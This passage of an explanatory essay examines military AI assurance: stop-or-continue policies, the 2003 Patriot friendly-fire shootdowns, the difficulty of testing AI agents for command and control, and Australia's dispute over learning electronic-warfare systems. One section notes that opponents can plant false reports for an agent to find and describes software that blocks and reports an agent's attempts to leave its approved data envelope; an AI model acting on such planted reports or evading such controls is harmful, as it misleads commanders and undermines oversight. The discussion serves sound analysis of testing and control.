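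The reply is that troops under attack have not agreed to a hard stop either. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a US defence official said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. This identifies who is accountable for a bad decision but does not protect the people in either column.

The better policy depends on the system. Continuing is easier to defend when stopping would cause serious harm almost at once and the people endangered by continuing can be warned or moved, as in the blood flight. A hard stop is easier to defend for an armed drone that can attack later, since waiting does little harm and a mistake could kill bystanders. A partial stop is often possible. For example, an air-defence battery can keep tracking aircraft but hold its fire until someone with a separate source of information confirms the target.

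### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar and interceptor missiles to defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April they shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the F-16. Nobody was hurt.

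A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought it was coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. They sent an electronic request for identification, received no answer and fired.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's wartime performance in a 2005 report. Together, the two inquiries describe several conditions that differed from those the system was set up for:

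- **The threat.** The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on types from around the world. The British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- **Communications.** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.
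- **Air traffic.** Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, its units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Even a small error rate mattered because there was so much air traffic. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

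The Patriot system reported the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and American radio interference may have been involved. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) links the false missile track to interference between Patriot radars operating unusually close together.

Other causes had nothing to do with leaving the envelope. The Tornado's identification equipment was not working, probably because of a power fault that gave its crew no warning. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little training in spotting false alarms. The electronic identification system had also performed poorly in many earlier exercises, according to the Defense Science Board, so it needed fixing whatever the conditions in Iraq.

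The Tornado case also shows a limit of asking an operator for approval. A person approved the launch, but relied mainly on information from the computer that had misclassified the aircraft as a missile. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile.

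A commander who treated the missing communications equipment as an exit from the operational design domain could have stopped relying on the computer's classifications alone. The battery might then have needed confirmation from its neighbour before firing on a supposed anti-radiation missile. That requirement would have moved some of the risk from the aircrew to the battery's crew. It might not have saved the F/A-18, which the system reported as a different kind of threat.

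### Command systems without a clear boundary

A Patriot battery has a known set of sensors, but Richard and colleagues argue that it is much harder to define an envelope for AI agents in command and control, the work of directing forces in an operation. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched a project of this kind, Agent Network. Its agents are meant to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders.

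Testers do not have to list everything an agent might do. But they need to divide the possibilities into groups, so that a few tests can represent each group. This works for wind speed, since a test at 8 m/s says something about 7 m/s. Richard and colleagues give several reasons why it may fail for agents:

- An agent chooses which sources to consult and which tools to use, so it partly creates its own inputs.
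- It keeps a memory, so it can differ from the version that testers examined even if nobody has updated it.
- Other agents may join the system after its approval, and the group may behave in ways that none of its members did alone.
- In a chain of steps, each output becomes the next input, which changes what repeated tests can show.

An opponent can add to these difficulties by planting false reports for an agent to find. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that the properties of agents weaken all eight.

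They think the available evidence cannot support a broad claim about a whole command system, but that narrower claims could become supportable as testing methods mature. For example, an army might limit an agent to planning supply routes in one province from three named data feeds, and erase its memory every night. Ordinary software could block any request for a fourth feed and report it as an attempted exit from the envelope. The agent would be less useful, and false information in one of the three feeds could still mislead it.

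Some of the evidence would have to come from actual use. Richard and colleagues therefore treat the decision to field an agent as needing ongoing review, since approval on the first day may not be justified a month later.

### Australia's dispute over electronic warfare

In Australia, the argument is about systems that are meant to change in the field. A "cognitive" electronic-warfare system observes radio signals, chooses a response and learns from the result. It can try to jam a signal that is not in any library of known threats. Its models may change hourly, while older systems typically receive updates every few months.

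Australia's defence policy on responsible AI requires people to be able to trace how an AI system's inputs lead to its outputs. It also makes officials personally accountable for what AI-enabled functions do. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026), an opinion article by someone whose company works on cognitive systems, argues that these requirements would keep such systems out of service. According to the article, nobody can trace inputs through a model with billions of parameters, and officials have good reason not to approve something they cannot predict but must answer for.

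The article proposes judging officials by how well they tested and supervised the system, much as armed forces judge soldiers by whether they acted reasonably. It also proposes keeping the strict standard for AI that helps kill people. Jamming a drone's control link has a reversible effect, although the article accepts that it can also disrupt civilian communications.

The article cites a 2025 exercise in Estonia as evidence that a learning jammer is needed. In the exercise, about ten drone operators put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. This is good evidence that the battalions were badly prepared for drones, but it does not show that a learning jammer would have saved them, because they did not have one.

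British and American rules partly support the proposal. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that explaining a single AI decision may be impossible, and relies on testing to establish how a system performs overall. The US Department of Defense exempts autonomous weapons from extra senior review if they use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Judging officials by the quality of their tests does not solve the problem of a jammer whose model changes every hour, because a test from last week examined a different model. The army could let the learning software choose how to jam while a fixed filter on the transmitter blocks emergency frequencies and caps the power. Engineers could test the filter thoroughly, and the claim that the jammer does not transmit on emergency channels would still hold after each change to the model. The army would still need new evidence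 to claim that the jammer can stop a new enemy drone.
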